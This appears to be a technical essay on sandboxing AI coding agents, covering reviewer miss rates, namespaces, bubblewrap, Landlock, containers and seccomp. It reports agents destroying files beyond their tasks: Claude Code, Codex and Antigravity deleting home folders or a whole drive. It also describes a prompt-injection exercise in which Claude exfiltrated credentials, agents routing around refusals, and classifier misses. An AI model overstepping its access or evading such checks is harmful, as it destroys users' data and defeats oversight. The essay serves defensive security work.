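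At the 11% miss rate from Anthropic's August study, auto mode would miss an average of 1.1 out of ten harmful attempts by an agent. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.89^10, or about 69%. At the testers' miss rate of 86.4%, the average rises to 8.6, and at least one miss is practically certain. A reviewer would need a miss rate of about 1% to bring the chance of any miss in ten attempts below 10%.

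The independence assumption can fail in either direction. Suppose auto mode always misses 11% of the kinds of harmful command and always catches the rest. If all ten attempts are of one randomly chosen kind, there is an 11% chance that all ten get through and an 89% chance that none do. The expected number of misses is still 1.1, but failures are rarer and larger. A user can also lower the chance of a later miss by noticing the first blocked attempt and ending the session.

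An attacker who learns from refusals raises the miss rate, because later attempts can target whatever the reviewer handles badly. An agent with no hostile intent can have a similar effect because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes, agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block, but the classifier still has to recognise a new route that is no safer. Approval fatigue also makes human reviewers more likely to miss things as a session goes on.

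Two reviewers can also miss the same commands. In Anthropic's study, auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of them, so 110 got past both. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding the testers as a second check after auto mode would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Multiplying the two miss rates, as people often do to estimate the value of a second check, would have given 9.5%.

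Isolation reduces the last factor, the damage per miss. In a hypothetical example, a miss causes 100 units of damage when the agent has all of the user's access and 5 units when it can reach only a disposable copy of the project.

| Reviewer | Expected misses in ten attempts | Expected harm without isolation | Expected harm with isolation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Testers in Anthropic's study | 8.6 | 864 | 43 |
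| Auto mode in the same study | 1.1 | 110 | 5.5 |

On these assumptions, the poor reviewer with isolation does better than the good reviewer without it. This result depends on how much damage the sandbox prevents. If half of the harmful attempts go through a service the agent must be able to use, such as a company database, those misses still cause 100 units of harm each. The average harm per miss then falls only to 52.5 units, and expected harm under auto mode falls to about 58. Replacing the testers with auto mode would then reduce harm more than adding the sandbox would.

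The damage figure should also reflect the actions that the reviewer misses, which may differ from harmful actions in general. In Wauters's game, players were best at stopping obvious destruction and worst at protecting credentials. If stealing credentials does more damage than deleting files, the average missed action does more damage than the average harmful action.

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, restricting network access, one form of isolation, cut the share of successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%. It also lowered the agents' score on legitimate tasks by 24.5 percentage points, since some of that work needed the network. Isolation can also help the reviewer, because actions that stay inside a sandbox need fewer prompts.

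## What can a missed command do when nothing isolates the agent?

Without isolation, the damage from a missed command depends on what the user's account can reach. Operating systems protect users from each other and system files from ordinary users, but they do much less to protect a user's files from programs that user starts. A missed command therefore usually can't damage the operating system, which the user could reinstall, but it can delete years of work or copy the keys to a company's servers.

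An accident in October 2025 shows how account permissions limit the damage. Claude Code ran a command on developer Mike Wolak's Ubuntu Linux system that started deleting from the top of the file system. According to *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a blog post by Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, the logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders. The kernel blocked those deletions because Wolak's account didn't own the files, but it allowed the others, and he lost everything his account owned.

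### What an ordinary account can reach

On a developer's laptop, the home folder usually holds code from many projects, personal documents and the credentials that programs use to log in elsewhere. The harm from a missed command, and the chance of undoing it, depend on which of these the command affects.

| What the account can reach | Main harm | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and documents | Deletion or theft | Deletion, if a copy survives elsewhere; theft, no |
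| SSH keys | Theft, then logins to other machines | The owner can withdraw the key, but must check every machine that accepted it |
| Cloud credentials | Theft, then copying or deletion of company data | The owner can revoke them, but can't recall copied data |
| Browser sessions | Use of the accounts the user is logged in to | Signing out everywhere usually ends the access, but not its effects |
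| Start-up files | Lasting access to the laptop | Yes, if the owner finds every change |
| Internal network | Spread to other machines | Each affected machine needs its own repair |

An SSH key is a file that lets its holder log in to other computers, such as a company's servers. A passphrase can protect the file, but once a developer unlocks the key for the day, other programs running under the same account can often use it. Cloud credentials let programs manage rented servers and storage. Revoking a stolen credential stops further use, but the thief may already have used it to create others. NVIDIA points out that access tokens often sit in the workspace too, so an agent can leak them without leaving its project folder.

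A browser session is the record that keeps a user logged in to a website. Someone who copies it can often act as that user without a password or a second login step, because the user has already logged in. Browsers usually encrypt these records, and some operating systems require the user's approval before releasing the key, so stealing a session tends to be harder than reading an unencrypted credentials file.

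A single missed command can give an attacker lasting access by adding a harmful line to a shell's start-up file. The shell runs that file whenever the user opens a terminal, so the line keeps running after the agent has stopped. It also runs outside any sandbox that the developer later puts around the agent. NVIDIA describes two related methods, changing the settings of common tools so that they send data to an attacker and placing a fake copy of a common program in the user's own program folder. If the owner can't be sure of finding every change, reinstalling the whole machine is safer than repairing it.

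A laptop on an office network can also reach internal websites, test databases and other machines that are closed to the public internet. Some of them trust any request from inside the network. NVIDIA considers remote access the most direct threat here, because a missed command can open a connection through which an attacker sends further commands. Those commands bypass both the agent and its policy check.

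An automated build server fetches each change to a project, compiles and tests it, and often publishes the result. It may hold credentials that few employees have, such as those for releasing software to customers, though it usually has no personal files or browser sessions. An attacker with these credentials could add malicious code to a release and reach everyone who installs it. Withdrawing the release would not repair their machines. Many build servers use a fresh machine for each job, which removes altered start-up files, but a stolen credential can keep working after the machine is gone.

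A flaw in Codex, since fixed, shows how much can depend on one credential. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that an attacker with access to a shared repository could hide a harmful command in the name of a branch (a separate line of work on the code). The attack could steal access tokens and affect several people on the same project. OpenAI's fixes included tighter control over which tokens its containers exposed, and limits on what the tokens could do and how long they lasted.

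### The reference case: a setup script

Suppose a developer downloads a project and asks an agent to get it running. The agent proposes to run the project's setup script, and the policy check approves because running a setup script is an ordinary way to do what the developer asked. The script installs the libraries the project needs, but it also reads a file of cloud credentials in the home folder, sends the contents to an outside server, and deletes a folder of documents outside the workspace.

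The harness starts the script as a process with the developer's user ID. When the script opens the credentials file, the kernel checks that ID against the file's owner and permissions. The developer may have made the file readable only by its owner, as security guides recommend. That keeps out other users of the computer, but the script runs as the owner, so the kernel lets it read the file.

Next, the script connects to the outside server. An ordinary account needs no special permission for this, and the script has a legitimate reason to use the network because it downloads libraries. The credentials are smaller than a short email. If the script encrypts the connection, an office firewall can detect where the data is going but not what it contains, and will probably let it through if it permits ordinary web traffic.

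The script then deletes the documents. On Linux and macOS, permission to delete a file depends mainly on the folder that contains it, so marking a document read-only doesn't protect it if the developer's account can change the folder. The documents also don't go to the Trash, because the Trash is a feature of the desktop software, and a program that calls the kernel to delete a file bypasses it.

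Finally, the script prints a message that setup is complete. The agent reads it and continues with the task, and the harness's log contains one approved command that finished normally. The developer may notice the missing documents within a day. The theft is harder to notice because the credentials file is unchanged, so the first sign may be an unexpected bill from the cloud provider.

The developer can restore the documents from a backup, unless the backup was on a connected drive, where the script could delete it too. The developer must also revoke the stolen credentials and search the cloud provider's records for anything the thief did with them. If the developer treats the incident only as lost files, the thief keeps access.

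The outcome would be the same if the script's author were malicious, if someone had tampered with one of its libraries, or if the agent had written the script itself under prompt injection, because the kernel would receive the same requests from the same user. To stop the theft, a sandbox would have to prevent the script from either reading the credentials or connecting to the outside server. To protect the documents, it would also have to limit changes outside the workspace.

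### When the user supplies the harmful instruction

A similar theft succeeded on a real agent in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise. An employee pasted in a prompt because a colleague's email asked them to run it, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

If a user asks for a bug fix and a planted file makes the agent upload credentials, a reviewer can notice that the action doesn't match the request. In the exercise, the action did match the request, and a reviewer had no way to know that the employee had pasted someone else's words without understanding them. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

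Asking the employee to confirm the upload might not have helped either, since the employee already believed the task was legitimate. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach. This is slightly too strong, because a policy check can also forbid sending secrets to outside addresses whatever the user wants, and auto mode now has such a rule. But the rule works only if the check can recognise the upload. In the exercise, Claude carried out the steps itself, so a check on its tool calls could have examined them. In the setup-script case, the check receives only the command that starts the script.

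After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack and might follow it. The team added a unique marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text. A harmful instruction can therefore spread through ordinary messages, even if nobody breaks into a second machine.

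### Deletions without an attacker

Unisolated agents have also destroyed files when nobody was attacking them. In July 2026, the AI investor Matt Shumer was using Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he had given it a cleanup task, and a second agent, whose job was to review the work, deleted most of his Mac's home folder before he stopped it. Shumer hadn't approved the delete command. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, reported that he had turned on full access mode, which let Codex run directly on his computer.

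OpenAI investigated "a handful" of such reports. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, as saying that the deletions most often happened in full access mode with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review in use. The model tried to point HOME, the environment variable that stores the home folder's location, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This kind of error is easy to make in a shell because changing a variable in one process doesn't affect processes that are already running or that start separately.

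Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model and extra safeguards in the harness, and said OpenAI would guide more users towards safer settings, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* later added that the company had strengthened its checks on risky deletions and trained the model to avoid them. These changes should make another accidental deletion less likely, but a mistaken command in full access mode can still delete just as much.

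In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up an old code repository. Claude's command listed three project folders to delete, followed by a two-character abbreviation for the user's home folder. Willison (2025) quotes Claude, which examined the log afterwards and identified the abbreviation as the cause of the problem. Docker's account doesn't establish whether the user approved the command, but anyone reviewing it quickly would have seen the three expected names first.

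The user lost documents, years of project files, family photos and the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Claude Code could no longer log in to its own service. Recovery software didn't help. When files are deleted, a modern Mac signals to its solid-state drive which storage blocks are now free, and the drive can clear them soon afterward.

The third accident happened during a safety test. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked the model Claude Fable for a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. According to Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, Fable began an unrequested critical review of its own design, and a safety classifier twice switched the work to another model, ending with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 correctly noticed that a link in the temporary folder could lead the script to delete data stored elsewhere. It wrote a deletion script that was supposed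 to work only inside the temporary folder and tested it by trying to delete the home folder, but the protection failed.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Guillemot lost 700 GB of data, including a week's work. The article suggests that the switch to another model may have contributed. But the test would have been dangerous with any model because a failure would destroy real files, whereas the same failure on a disposable copy would have been a useful result.

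Wolak's case differs from the other three. Docker reports that he had not turned off permission prompts, and that Claude Code's permission system failed to detect how destructive the command would become once the shell interpreted it. This makes his accident the clearest policy miss of the four. Shumer's was not strictly a miss, because his settings left no check in place, but the loss would have been the same if a check had wrongly approved the command.

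How these accidents ended depended mostly on backups. Joey Kudish, another developer whose home folder Codex began deleting in July 2026, recovered his files from backups, according to Ticong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records that Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted a user's whole D: drive in November 2025 when he had asked it to clear a project's cache. He couldn't recover the deleted files, but he had copies of most of them on another drive, according to Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025).

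Most public information about these accidents comes from users' own posts and screenshots, although OpenAI confirmed the pattern in Codex. We can't tell from these reports how often such accidents happen. Sottiaux called them extremely rare, but calculating a rate would require the number of sessions in full access mode as well as the number of deletions. Public reports probably also overrepresent deletions, because people are more likely to notice missing files than a password that an agent accidentally copied into a public log.

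In most of these cases, the agent had a legitimate reason to delete something but got the location wrong. To prevent that, a policy check has to work out which files a command will affect before it runs, including how the shell will interpret abbreviations, variables and links. The kernel receives each deletion request after the shell has interpreted the command, so it can refuse requests outside a permitted folder without predicting them.

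## What do namespaces and containers keep a command from reaching?

Ordinary file permissions can't protect a developer's credentials from a command that runs as the developer. Linux namespaces can hide the credentials file by giving the command its own view of the computer, and containers combine namespaces with several other limits. In both cases, the command can still reach the folders and connections the developer makes available to it, so a careless choice can undo the protection.

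### What each namespace hides

A namespace gives a group of processes what looks like its own copy of a shared part of the system. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types. The mount, process, network, user and inter-process communication namespaces matter most for agents. The other three cover the computer's name, its clocks and the layout of control groups.

The mount namespace determines which files a process can find. Linux builds its single tree of folders by mounting, or attaching, disks, folders and temporary storage at points in the tree. Each mount namespace has its own list of these attachments. The list starts as a copy of the parent's, according to Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*, so a new mount namespace hides nothing until a program changes the list. Copying the list doesn't copy the files, so if a folder appears in two namespaces, a process that deletes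 a file from it in one deletes it in both.

In a process namespace, a process can see and signal only the processes in its own namespace and in any nested below it. A command that the policy check missed therefore can't stop the developer's editor or backup program. The Linux manual page *pid_namespaces(7)* recommends also mounting a fresh copy of `/proc`, the folder where Linux provides information about running processes, because the old copy still lists the processes outside. When the first process in the namespace ends, the kernel kills all the others, so a background program started by a command can't keep running after the sandbox ends.

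A network namespace has its own network devices, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers, according to the Linux manual page *network_namespaces(7)*. A new one contains only a loopback device, which carries traffic between programs in the same namespace. A command run there can't reach the internet, the office network or any database the developer runs on the same laptop.

Programs on one machine can also communicate through Unix sockets, many of which have a file path. Neither a network namespace nor an inter-process namespace hides those sockets. According to *ipc_namespaces(7)* in the Linux man-pages, an inter-process namespace isolates only certain kinds of shared memory, message queues and semaphores that have no file path. If a command can see a socket's path and has permission, it can usually connect.

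A user namespace lets a process have one user ID inside the namespace and another outside. The process can be root, the Linux administrator, inside the namespace while remaining an ordinary user on the host. Its root powers apply only to things the namespace controls, such as its own mounts, so it still can't set the system clock or load code into the kernel. When the process tries to access a file, the kernel translates its ID back and checks the outside user's permissions, according to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*. If root inside the namespace maps to the developer's account and the credentials file is visible to the process, the process can read it just as the developer can.

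User namespaces are the only type of namespace that a user can create without special privileges. That user can then create the other types inside it, so a developer can sandbox an agent without administrator rights.

### Building a sandbox with bubblewrap

Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that sets up namespaces and then runs a command inside them. The agent in the code editor Zed uses it, and *Securing agents* notes that Codex can too. Debian's *Bubblewrap*, the program's README, warns that the protection depends entirely on the options the calling program chooses, so Bubblewrap is not a ready-made sandbox.

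The following simplified command would run a project's setup script on a typical Linux system:

```
bwrap \
  --unshare-all \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
  --bind /home/dev/project /home/dev/project \
  --chdir /home/dev/project \
  --clearenv \
  --setenv PATH /usr/bin --setenv HOME /home/dev \
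  --new-session --die-with-parent \
  ./setup.sh
```

Bubblewrap always creates a new mount namespace, which starts as an empty folder tree in temporary storage. The first option adds new user, process, network and inter-process namespaces, among others. No later part of the command restores the network, so the script has only a loopback device.

The next options fill the empty tree. `--ro-bind` makes the host's `/usr` folder, which holds most programs and libraries, available read-only in the sandbox, and the symlinks let programs find its contents at their usual paths. `--bind` does the same for the workspace but allows changes. The workspace needs a parent folder, so bubblewrap creates a temporary `/home/dev` that contains only the project. Before the script starts, bubblewrap makes the new tree the root and detaches the old one, so no path leads to the rest of the host's files.

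`--clearenv` removes nearly all environment variables, which might otherwise carry access keys into the sandbox. `--new-session` disconnects the script from the developer's terminal. Without this or an equivalent system-call filter, a sandboxed program could feed keystrokes to the terminal, where the shell would run them outside the sandbox. `--die-with-parent` ends the sandbox if the program that launched it exits.

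Bubblewrap applies some protections even when the caller sets no options. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, the sandboxed process has no capabilities (the individual permissions that make up root's authority) unless the caller adds them. Bubblewrap also sets a kernel flag that stops set-user-ID programs from running with their owner's authority.

Bubblewrap applies file options in the order they appear, so a later mount can cover part of an earlier one. A developer can mount the workspace and then place an empty file over the one that holds its passwords. Bubblewrap can also mount a folder so that changes go to temporary storage and the original stays intact. Guillemot's deletion test would have done no lasting damage to files mounted this way.

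### The setup script inside the sandbox

In this sandbox, the setup script from the reference case fails at all three of its harmful acts. When it tries to open the cloud credentials, the kernel returns a "no such file" error before comparing user IDs, the check the script passed when it ran without isolation. The connection to the outside server fails because the network namespace has no route to another machine. The deletion fails because the documents folder isn't visible to the script. If the script creates a folder with the same name and deletes that, it changes only temporary storage.

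Either the mount namespace or the network namespace can stop the theft on its own, which helps when the other has a gap. For example, the script could read any access keys in the workspace, but it couldn't send them to the outside server.

The sandbox also breaks the legitimate part of the script, which needs the network to install libraries. The developer can download the libraries beforehand and mount them read-only, or let the sandbox connect to the package server through a proxy. Allowing full network access is easier, but it removes the second barrier to theft.

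How much of the agent runs inside the sandbox also affects the network setting. Zed sandboxes individual terminal commands, so the editor can still contact the model while a command has no network access. ai-jail, a launcher built on bubblewrap, puts the whole agent inside the sandbox, a design that Pirch and colleagues call a wrapper. With a wrapper, developers don't have to retrofit security into an existing agent, but an agent that uses a remote model needs a network connection. By default, ai-jail leaves the network open. Its stricter lockdown mode blocks network access, and the developer then has to permit any port the agent needs.

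Bubblewrap exits with an error if it can't set up the sandbox, except for certain minor failures when the caller has declared that it doesn't need a security boundary. The program that calls bubblewrap may still run the command, though. Zed, for example, may run it without a sandbox and show a warning if bubblewrap is missing or can't start, according to Zed's *Sandboxing* documentation.

Such failures can happen on an ordinary machine. Since version 23.10, Ubuntu has restricted the creation of user namespaces by ordinary programs, because attackers had used them in various attacks. It enforces this through AppArmor, which lets administrators limit what particular programs can do. Ubuntu 25.04 and later include an exception for bubblewrap, but users of older versions may have to install one. They can also turn off the restriction for every program, but an exception for bubblewrap alone keeps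 other programs restricted.

### Landlock and Seatbelt

Some tools stop working when familiar folders are missing. Landlock, another Linux feature, avoids this by leaving the folder tree unchanged and restricting what a process can do with it. A process gives the kernel a list of folders and permitted operations, such as reading anywhere but writing only in the workspace, and gives up the rest. The process needs no administrator rights, and the programs it starts inherit its limits. A harness can start a helper process that limits itself this way and then runs the agent's command.

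If the list left out the credentials folder, the setup script would get a permission error when it tried to open the credentials. The script could still detect that the file exists, which the bubblewrap sandbox would hide. Knowing that a file exists rarely helps someone steal its contents, but file names can be confidential, for example when they contain client names.

Bubblewrap's maintainers leave Landlock to the programs that call bubblewrap. ai-jail applies Landlock after setting up the namespaces, partly to protect against a flaw in them. On kernels too old to support Landlock, ai-jail runs without it, so the same settings can give weaker protection. On newer kernels, Landlock can also restrict network connections by port, but a rule that allows the standard HTTPS port allows connections to almost any website, including an attacker's.

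macOS has no Linux-style namespaces, and its nearest counterpart to Landlock is Seatbelt, which also attaches a set of rules to a process. Developers use it through a command called `sandbox-exec`. Apple has deprecated that command, so it still works but could disappear in a later version. Seatbelt can't replace the home folder with an empty one, so ai-jail's private-home mode on a Mac blocks normal access to the real folder instead.

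Zed's rules for Seatbelt also limit which macOS system services a command can contact. Some of those services can launch applications, and an application started that way would run outside the sandbox. Rules that covered only files and the internet would not prevent this.

The code editor Cursor uses Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock with a system-call filter on Linux. Its agent can work freely in the project but needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) reports that this setup reduced interruptions by about 40% compared with asking for approval of every command.

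### What a container adds

Docker and similar programs start a container from an image, a package of the programs, libraries and settings the container needs. The image replaces the host folders used in the bubblewrap example. It doesn't include the developer's home folder, so a command in the container can reach that folder only if someone mounts it.

A container also belongs to a control group, which can limit how much processor time, memory and disk traffic it uses and how many processes it starts. Suppose an agent writes a test that keeps launching copies of itself. With a suitable limit, the test eventually fails and the rest of the laptop stays usable. But reading a credentials file takes almost no memory or processor time, so control groups don't stop an agent from stealing credentials.

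Programs in containers often run as root, but a container normally receives only some of root's capabilities, so its root user can do less than the host's. Each capability permits certain actions, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel. If the container has no user namespace of its own, its root user has the same ID as the host's root and is restricted largely by the capabilities it lacks.

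Docker also applies a seccomp filter by default. According to shayon.dev, the filter blocks around 40 to 50 of Linux's roughly 340 system calls, including calls that ordinary programs rarely need.

### The setup script in a badly configured container

Suppose the developer runs the setup script as root in a Docker container. The whole home folder is mounted so that the agent can find its settings and downloaded packages, and the network is open so that the script can install libraries. The kernel lets the script read the credentials at the mounted path, and the script sends them to the outside server. If the home folder is writable, the script can also delete the developer's real documents rather than copies from the image.

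The script is still inside the container. The container's process namespace hides the developer's other programs, its control group limits memory, and the seccomp filter blocks dozens of system calls. None of these prevents the theft, which requires only opening a file and making a web connection. Both are normal operations that the developer's own settings permitted.

Mounting the home folder read-only would keep a command from changing or deleting the documents, but not from stealing the credentials, which only requires reading them. The following comparison assumes that the credentials and documents are in the home folder, outside the workspace.

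| Set-up | Read the credentials | Send them out | Delete the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bubblewrap command above | No, the file is absent | No, there is no network | No, the folder is absent |
| Zed's default sandbox | Yes | No, there is no network | No, the folder is read-only |
| Zed's sandbox with all network access approved | Yes | Yes | No |
| Container with a read-only home folder and open network | Yes | Yes | No |
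| Container with a writable home folder and open network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zed's default is a reasonable compromise for everyday work because programs can find the settings and libraries they need elsewhere on the machine. But it leaves only the network restriction to protect the developer's credentials from a command the policy check missed. A user who approves unrestricted access to install one package removes that protection, even though the approval prompt may appear to concern only the package. Approving a single host is safer, and Zed supports that on macOS and Linux but not on Windows.

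### Settings that cancel the protection

The easiest mistake is to mount too many folders, since each one solves some practical problem. In its default mode, ai-jail starts with an empty home folder and then adds many of the user's settings folders. It always leaves out the usual locations of SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials, but it mounts `.config` with write access. Google's cloud tools normally store their credentials there, so a command that the policy check missed could read them and, if the network is open, send them out. The private-home option leaves out the settings folders. Starting with nothing and adding specific folders follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

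Secrets can also enter through environment variables, because ai-jail by default passes on those from the developer's shell, including any that hold access keys. It can cover secret files in the workspace with empty ones, but only the secret files the developer lists.

Access to the container manager is more dangerous than access to the home folder. Docker's manager is a background program that usually runs as root on the host and receives requests through a Unix socket. A process that can use the socket can request a new container with far more access than its own. Debian says it is trivial to turn this access into full control of the host. Developers sometimes mount the socket so that an agent can build and test containers, and ai-jail mounts it by default if it exists, unless `--no-docker` is set. Zed's sandbox blocks all Unix sockets, including the desktop's message bus, which could also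 let a process run commands outside the sandbox.

Running a container in Docker's privileged mode is another mistake. Developers often do this to build a smaller sandbox inside the container, because mounting a new `/proc` there can require a capability the container lacks. Privileged mode supplies that capability, but it also grants all the others, removes the seccomp filter and gives the container access to the host's devices. The result may be weaker than an ordinary container with no inner sandbox. shayon.dev recommends granting only the missing capability, or choosing an isolation method that doesn't need host privileges. A user namespace can also remove the need for privileged mode.

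The agent shouldn't be able to influence the options that create its own sandbox. Zed refuses to use bubblewrap if it runs with root authority, because text influenced by the model could affect some of the options passed to it. ai-jail normally stores its settings in a file in the project folder and encourages teams to share it. It hides the file from the agent, but a downloaded project could include settings that mount too much, just as a repository could include a harmful Claude Code hook. Developers can ignore the existing file with `--clean`, or print the bubblewrap command with `--dry-run` and check its mounts before starting the sandbox.

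Testing the finished sandbox can catch mistakes that are easy to miss in a long list of options. The developer can put a dummy credentials file in the home folder, then try from inside the sandbox to read it and to connect to a server that should be out of reach. Both attempts should fail. The test is worth repeating after each settings change, because one added mount or network permission can alter the result.

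Careful settings can't protect against flaws in the software that creates the container. In January 2024, a flaw in runc, the program that Docker and many other tools use to start containers, let containers access the host's files. The mount namespace was intact, but runc had left a connection to the host's file system open when it handed control to the container. Three more runc flaws in 2025 let containers write to protected locations on the host. Updating runc fixes these flaws, but every container still shares the host's kernel, and a serious enough kernel flaw can give a command access to files that no one mounted in the container.

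## What do seccomp filters add, and what can they not judge?

Because all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, a flaw in any system call that a command can make may let it escape its container. Ordinary programs never use many of these calls. Seccomp, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a process give up the calls it doesn't need, so it can't exploit most flaws in the code that handles them. Seccomp does much less to protect a developer's credentials, because a program reads a credentials file with the same system calls as a source file.

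### What a filter receives and returns

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs before carrying out each system call a process makes. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the kernel gives the filter the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as raw numbers. The filter can compare these with fixed values. It keeps no record of earlier calls (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, *SysComb*, 2026), so it can't enforce a rule such as "no new connections after opening a confidential file".

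The filter returns an action, which can be to allow the call, refuse it with an error code, kill the process, or notify a supervisor, a separate process that then decides how to handle the call. If a process has several filters, the kernel runs them all and applies the strictest action, so an extra filter can't loosen the limits.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says the biggest pitfall is forgetting to check the architecture. Some processors accept system calls under more than one numbering scheme, and the same number can mean a different call in each. A filter that checks only the number may therefore block the wrong call and allow the dangerous one.

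### Why a process can't remove its filter

An ordinary process must set a flag called "no new privileges", which bubblewrap also sets, before it can install a filter. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, a process can't unset the flag, and every process it starts inherits the flag.

Without this requirement, a user could sabotage a privileged program. Suppose a set-user-ID program starts as root and then makes a system call to switch to an ordinary user. A malicious filter could skip that call and report success, so code meant to run as an ordinary user would run as root. Refusing the call and returning an error can also be dangerous. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) found that several common FreeBSD services never checked whether the switch had worked, and advised killing such a program instead of refusing the call.

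A seccomp filter stays in place when a process loads a new program, and child processes inherit it. If they didn't, a harmful command could escape the filter by starting another process. The kernel also provides no way to remove a filter, since a harmful command could then remove it before doing anything else.

As with Landlock, a harness should apply the filter to a new child process. If the harness filtered itself, it would be under the same limits until it exited.

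### A small filter at work

The following pseudocode refuses new internet sockets, mounting and process tracing:

```
for each system call:
    if it does not use the standard x86-64 convention:
        kill the process
    if it is "socket" and the first argument is IPv4 or IPv6:
        return "permission denied"
    if it is "mount" or "ptrace":
        return "permission denied"
    otherwise:
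        allow the call
```

A program calls `socket` to create a communication endpoint, and the first argument is a number that identifies the type of network. `ptrace` lets one process inspect and change another, which is useful for debugging but also for stealing secrets from memory.

Suppose the agent runs `cat README.md` under this filter. The harness's child process installs the filter and calls `execve` to load `cat`. The filter allows this because `execve` isn't on its list. `cat` then makes an `openat` call to open the file, `read` calls to get its contents and `write` calls to print them. The filter runs on each call and allows it. The kernel then applies its own permission checks, so `openat` can still fail if the user doesn't have permission to read the file.

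If the agent runs a download program instead, the program loads normally but gets "permission denied" when it calls `socket`. It will probably report a network error and exit. The Linux manual gives a similar example with `whoami`, which prints the current user's name. When a filter refuses `write`, `whoami` starts but can't print anything.

This example is too simple for real use. It lists the calls to refuse, but the Linux man-pages strongly recommend listing the calls to allow, because someone must update a list of refusals whenever Linux adds a dangerous call. A program can also make different system calls from the ones named in its source code. Since version 2.26, the GNU C library's `open` function has used the `openat` system call, so a filter that refused only `open` would miss most attempts to open files.

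The filter blocks only new internet sockets, so a child process that inherits an open connection from the harness can still send data through it with an ordinary `write` call. The harness should close such connections before the child's code runs.

### Docker's default profile

Docker's default filter, or profile, blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls, according to Docker's current documentation, though a table on the same page lists 55, including obsolete calls and some that the profile blocks only in certain uses. The profile is an allow list, so any call that isn't on it returns an error.

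Many of the blocked calls would fail anyway. Mounting, for instance, requires a capability that a container normally lacks, so the filter is a backup in case someone grants that capability by mistake. The filter matters more for other calls. The kernel's keyring, where programs can store keys and passwords, has no namespace, so Docker blocks the calls that use it. Docker also blocks io_uring, a newer interface for fast input and output, because attackers can exploit flaws in it to break out of containers.

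A kernel flaw called Copy Fail showed a use and a limit of such a filter. The flaw affects the kernel's encryption interface, which programs reach through a special type of socket. Docker added a rule against that type, which the filter can recognise from the first argument to `socket`. But some older 32-bit programs create sockets through `socketcall`, which passes only the memory address where the details are stored. Moby's *Releases*, the release notes for Docker's security profiles, explain that a filter can't read the socket type at that address.

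Docker first blocked `socketcall` entirely, but this broke more 32-bit programs than its developers expected. They removed the block in May 2026 and moved the rule to AppArmor and a similar system called SELinux, both of which can check the socket's type when the kernel creates it. Docker's documentation still lists `socketcall` as blocked. Docker kept the original `socket` rule as an extra defence, but in its post on the flaw it called a kernel update "the real fix".

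The default profile has to be fairly permissive because Docker can't predict which programs people will run. Coding agents have the same problem, since one shell may run a compiler, a package manager and a database in the same hour. Rossi and colleagues report that most production applications install an overly permissive filter at startup and rarely tighten it later. Their system, SysComb, switches filters as a program moves between stages, without changes to the program or the kernel. But a developer must mark where each stage begins, which isn't practical for a script an agent has just written.

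### Why a filter can't tell files or web hosts apart

When a program opens a file, it stores the file's name in its own memory and passes the kernel the address of that memory, called a pointer. The filter receives the address but can't read the name stored there. It may be unable to distinguish opening the project's README from opening the developer's cloud credentials, because the two calls can differ only in an address that has no fixed connection to either file.

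A seccomp filter also can't check the destination of a `connect` call, because the call passes a pointer to the network address and the filter can't read the memory it points to. The filter therefore can't allow connections to a package server while refusing connections to an attacker's. Even reading the address wouldn't always identify the website, since many websites can share one address. Calls that delete files use pointers too, so a filter can refuse deletion altogether but can't limit it to one folder.

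The kernel's developers deliberately prevented filters from reading file names from memory, because the program could change a name after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes filters as a tool for people who build sandboxes. Rules about what programs may do with particular data are left to other security mechanisms.

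### The setup script with only a filter

Suppose the setup script from the reference case runs under the developer's account with no isolation except a seccomp filter.

| Filter | Read the credentials | Send them out | Delete the documents | Download libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's default profile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The example filter above | Yes | Not directly | Yes | No |

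Docker's profile stops none of the harm, because the script does only what installers normally do. The example filter stops the direct theft only by blocking all new internet connections, which also breaks the installation. If it also blocked deletion, it would break the many installers that remove their temporary files.

The example filter may also only delay the theft, because the script could still add a line to the shell's start-up file. That line would later run without the filter and could send the credentials out. Landlock or a mount namespace could block the change to the start-up file.

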